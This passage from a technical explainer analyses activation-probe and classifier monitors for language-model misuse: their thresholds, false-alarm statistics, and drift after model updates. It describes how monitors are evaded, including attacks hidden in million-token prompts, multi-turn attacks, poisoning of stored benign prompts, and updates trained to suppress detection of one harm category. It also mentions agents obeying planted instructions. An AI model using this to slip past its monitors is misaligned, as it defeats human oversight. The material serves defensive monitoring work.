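Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. This assumes that the checks are fully independent, which is unlikely within one task. Without that assumption, the chance over ten checks could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no two ever do. If the checks are independent, an operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check to keep the chance at 5% for a task with ten checks.

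### Google's probes and very long prompts

Length causes a similar problem within a single prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts could fail on long ones. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The long attacks hid a request for help with a cyberattack in code from GitHub repositories, in prompts approaching a million tokens.

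Suppose, as an invented example, that a probe scores each harmless token −1 and each of ten attack tokens +5, and flags a prompt if the average score is above zero. In a 20-token prompt, the average is +2, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt, the same attack raises the average only from −1 to −0.994, so the probe misses it.

An attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks. Its token weights must add up to 1, so many lightly weighted code tokens can together outweigh a few heavily weighted ones. The paper attributes false alarms on long prompts to this design, but the probe raised none in the paper's results.

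One of Google's new designs, MultiMax, doesn't average at all. It has several scoring heads, each with a learned vector v_h, and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it. The attack's score no longer depends on prompt length, but a single stray token can now cause a false alarm, and a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens.

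As a compromise, the design that Google selected for further tests takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest one. In the example, with equal weights, the window that contains the attack scores +5. A window with one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 scores −0.4, so the probe does not flag it.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
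|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% |
| MultiMax | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 31% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it cost 22 times as much. None of the probes in the table did well on multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed about twice as many of these attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

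Google set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error. False positives in ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 requests per million, while one point of missed attacks is a single attack. The weights therefore make one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false flags, and an operator who has people review every flag might choose different weights. The weighting also makes the paper's summary figure easy to misread, since the selected probe had a weighted error of only 2.6% but missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

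### Sending only the doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade combines a detector that uses little compute with one that uses much more. In Google's version, a probe scores each prompt. The system lets the prompt through if the score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and has a language model decide the cases in between.

Sending about 8% of the probe's cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, but the uncertainty was large enough that the ranking could change. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending Flash more cases than the optimum raised the error again. The cascade can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because Flash never receives it.

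These results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, and they are good evidence that activation probes are practical for a large service and need little enough compute to run there. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes only on users' prompts, not on steering vectors, edited reasoning or the model's replies, so the results don't show whether the probes would detect tampering.

Anthropic's system also reads the reply. In 2025, Anthropic tried reusing the guarded model's activations to reduce the compute its safety classifiers need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that uses this idea to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all the model's layers at every token as the model writes.

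Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat the harmless opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, to smooth out isolated spikes, then weight each position t by its smoothed score z_t:

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z)

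For smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. Training therefore hardly penalises the low scores at the start of a harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, nearly the whole penalty falls on the one high score, which would have caused a false alarm.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

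final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining a probe with a text classifier stopped more jailbreaks from human testers than either did alone. The scores of the probe and the text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. The probe had no information absent from the text (see the section on theory), but it made different mistakes from the text classifier.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the existing safeguards. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the combined system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

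| System | Compute cost, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

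The saving in compute is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues also call the last system the most robust, but there is little evidence that it is more robust than the other cascade. At the other cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one in the last system could easily be luck. Still, the testers were trying to beat the system they faced, which makes this a harder test than Google's single-attempt red-teaming prompts.

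A flag rate of 0.05%, or 5 requests in 10,000, is low, but it doesn't measure how many flags were correct. If 1 request in 10,000 sought this kind of help, at most 1 flag in 5 could be correct.

Monitoring can take much more compute when it covers more than one kind of misuse. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure isn't comparable with the 3.5% in the table, which is a share of the older safeguard's cost. It also doesn't separate activation probes from the rest of the monitoring.

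### A high AUROC with nothing detected

A detector that needs little compute is useful only if it catches attacks at a false-positive rate the operator can accept. Gao tested detectors in four settings, fixing each threshold on one set of cases and measuring the results on another. The table shows the results for a target of at most 5% false positives. The text baselines used word features, and in the refusal and planted-instruction settings they also used predictions from a larger language model.

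| What the detector predicts | AUROC, activation probe | Normal cases for setting the threshold | Recall (false positives), activation probe | Recall (false positives), text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 0.94 | 69 | 50% (1.0%) | 38% (0.3%) |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.93 | 372 | 72% (1.8%) | 61% (4.7%) |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.92 | 100 | 0% (0%) | 5% (2.7%) |
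| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.87 | 23 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The third row is the most relevant to manipulation. Gao ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated applications, with ten attempts at each case. The probe averaged the activations just after the agent read a planted instruction, before it acted. It detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction on at least one attempt. A second probe, which used only the last token's activations, detected two of the 38, as did the text baseline.

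A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 can still miss every manipulated case when false alarms are limited to 5%, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. Suppose 8% of normal cases score higher than every manipulated case, and the other 92% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then exactly 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of normal cases is higher than every manipulated case's score.

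The contrast in Gao's experiment also arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the false-positive rate counts a case as a false alarm if any safe attempt in it crosses the threshold. Each case has ten chances to raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. An agent that tries each task only once would have a different false-positive rate. The test also had two fewer positive cases than Gao's planned minimum.

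The first two rows are more encouraging because the probes detected more than the text baselines did. The probes' false-positive rates were also well below the 5% allowed, so they might have caught more with slightly lower thresholds. However, the baseline for high-stakes prompts used only word features, and a stronger one might have matched the probe.

A detector with a higher AUROC can also perform worse at the threshold in use. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal detector to perform well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered recall.

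### Why 59 normal cases are the minimum

The web-agent setting had no valid threshold because it had only 23 normal cases, and at least 59 are needed for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is no more than 5%. The strictest threshold that can be set from m normal cases is their highest score, with an alarm only for scores above it. Its true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m cases came from the lowest-scoring 95% of normal cases. If the cases are independent, the probability of that is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59.

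For a false-positive rate α and an accepted risk of error δ, the requirement is

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a 10% threshold requires 29 cases, a 1% threshold 299, and a 0.01% threshold about 30,000. The last figure matters for the base-rate example, where nearly half the flags were correct only at a rate of about 0.01%.

With the minimum number of normal cases, the detector can flag only cases that score higher than all of them, so its recall may be low. More normal cases allow a lower threshold. The refusal setting had 372, so Gao could set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score. Ten attempts at one task don't count as ten cases, because they aren't independent.

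The calculation also assumes that the normal cases used to set the threshold resemble those that occur in use. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of normal cases flagged 18.7% with the last-token probe and 20.0% with the text baseline. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a result at least as bad as the probe's less than 0.2% of the time, so the cases used to set the threshold must have differed from the test cases. The overall rates also don't show that, with the limit set at 5%, every correct detection came from Slack, one of the simulated applications.

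### When the model changes under the probe

A threshold that was right for one version of a model can be wrong for the next. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds.

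Replacing the original Mistral-7B with its chat version produced the largest change. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because scores increased for harmful prompts as well as benign ones.

Across 18 comparisons covering 16 model updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. The large drop in false positives came between two releases of Mistral's chat model. The probe flagged about a twentieth as many benign prompts as before, but recall also fell from 74% to 37%.

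Eight of the ten increases occurred in a group of nine comparisons, nearly all of which replaced a base model, trained only to continue text, with its chat version. An operator would more often replace one chat model with another. In the nine comparisons closer to that kind of update, the rate at least doubled in two. It roughly doubled between the 8-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but hardly changed between those of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. The two groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference between them.

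The AUROC misses these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same but more benign prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim therefore propose a check that needs only stored benign prompts. The operator scores these prompts with the old and new models and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each set of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold T is 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ), with Φ as in the section on theory. The check divides the new share by the old:

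ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old)/σ_old)]

The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the old scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimated false-positive rate rises to 6.4% and the check raises an alarm.

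Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. It detected 92% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC detected 2%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected 97%, but it raised alarms on nearly half of the harmless updates. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold did about as well as the proposed check, so an operator may not need the bell-curve estimate.

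Recalculating the threshold from the new model's scores on the stored benign prompts returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons of the first group. It does not always restore recall. For the Mistral update, recall after recalculation was 35%, compared with 40% before the update.

Attackers can then target the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a threshold set to flag 1% of them lies near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaces ten of them with the highest-scoring harmful prompts fills the top ten places and pushes the threshold above every benign score. In this test, recall fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

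Methods that use live traffic instead of stored prompts can fail when the share of harmful prompts changes. One such method adjusts the threshold so that the detector flags the same share of traffic before and after the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, the method raised the threshold to avoid flagging more traffic, and recall fell to between 20% and 32%.

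An attacker who controls the update can hide more. Shire and Kim trained updates that lowered the probe's scores for one category of harm while leaving its scores for the others nearly unchanged. For one of three categories, three of five attempts substantially reduced detection without triggering the AUROC rule or Shire and Kim's own check. Testing the probe on held-out, labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed all three of these attacks. Shire and Kim added this test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it. The result is still a good reason to test recall as well as false positives after each update.

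### Moving a probe to another model

A probe usually cannot run on a different model at all, because the activations may have a different length and the same direction may mean something else. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each activation by its distance from a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the activations of all layers into one long vector u, do the same for each anchor to get v, and measure the angle between them:

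distance = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

With 300 anchors, 300 angles represent each prompt, whatever the size of the model. Rotating the activation space does not change these angles. If two models arrange the same examples in similar ways, a probe trained on one model's angles should work on the other's. The new model has to process the anchors once, but the operator doesn't need labelled examples from it.

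On average, probes moved to another model kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. At that rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would still have at least 0.84 after the move. Some probes transferred poorly. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725. It hardly fell, from 0.962 to 0.959, on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, where the probe had to predict the correct answer. When the researchers used other models to choose the best probe to transfer, the AUROC for detecting unsafe replies was 0.864 on one dataset and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the model they monitored.

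These results mainly concern ranking, and Shire and Kim showed that a probe can keep ranking examples well even when its threshold no longer works. An operator who moves a probe this way would still need to set a new threshold on benign prompts and measure recall on harmful ones.

### What an alarm should trigger

At a precision of 1 in 112, stopping every flagged task would interrupt 111 harmless tasks for each manipulated one. Logging flagged tasks is much less disruptive and lets an investigator look for patterns later, such as many weak alarms from one account. A second check can then reduce the number of cases that need a stronger response.

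A second check helps more when its mistakes differ from the first detector's. In the example of a million requests at the start of this section, the second check might also have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, 81 manipulated requests and about 100 normal ones stay flagged, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 20% of the normal requests that fooled the first detector, about 2,000 false alarms remain and only 1 flag in 26 is correct. Cunningham and colleagues' finding about correlated scores is therefore a reason to pair an activation probe with a text classifier instead of a second probe of the same kind.

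The right second check also depends on the suspected manipulation. An operator can use the trusted copy to check for activation injection. Other options are to compare an agent's next action with what the user asked for, or to compare the reasoning with a protected record of what the model wrote.

Anthropic also uses the guarded model itself as a monitor. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude answers a short question about the safety of each conversation after replying, giving the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Like an activation probe, this saves compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Comparing it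 with another classifier would not reveal harms that both missed. Like other self-reports, Claude's answers would also be a poor second check for activation injection.

OpenAI monitors its internal use of its models with a series of checks that take increasing effort. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The system looks for misaligned models and unauthorised actions by agents, so its purpose is closer to detecting altered behavior than that of Google's and Anthropic's misuse filters.

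Human review is often too slow when an agent is about to act. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), a core approach is to use monitors that stop an agent before it can cause harm, typically another AI that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this approach relies on are weakening in the institute's tests of frontier models. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) judged that methods which read a model's internal state, such as activation monitors, were not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

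An operator can therefore base the response on the possible damage as well as the score. If an agent is only reading documents, logging the alarm and running a second check is usually enough. If it is about to send money or delete files, the operator can hold that action while the second check runs, so a false alarm delays the task without ending it. Ending the task makes sense when the second check confirms the alarm, or when the action is irreversible and no second check is available in time. Ending it also reveals to an attacker that the detector fired, so quiet review may be safer when the possible damage is small.

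A detector should only log its detections if its threshold was set using too few independent normal cases. The same applies when the model it monitors has just changed, until the operator has measured the detector's false-positive rate and recall again.
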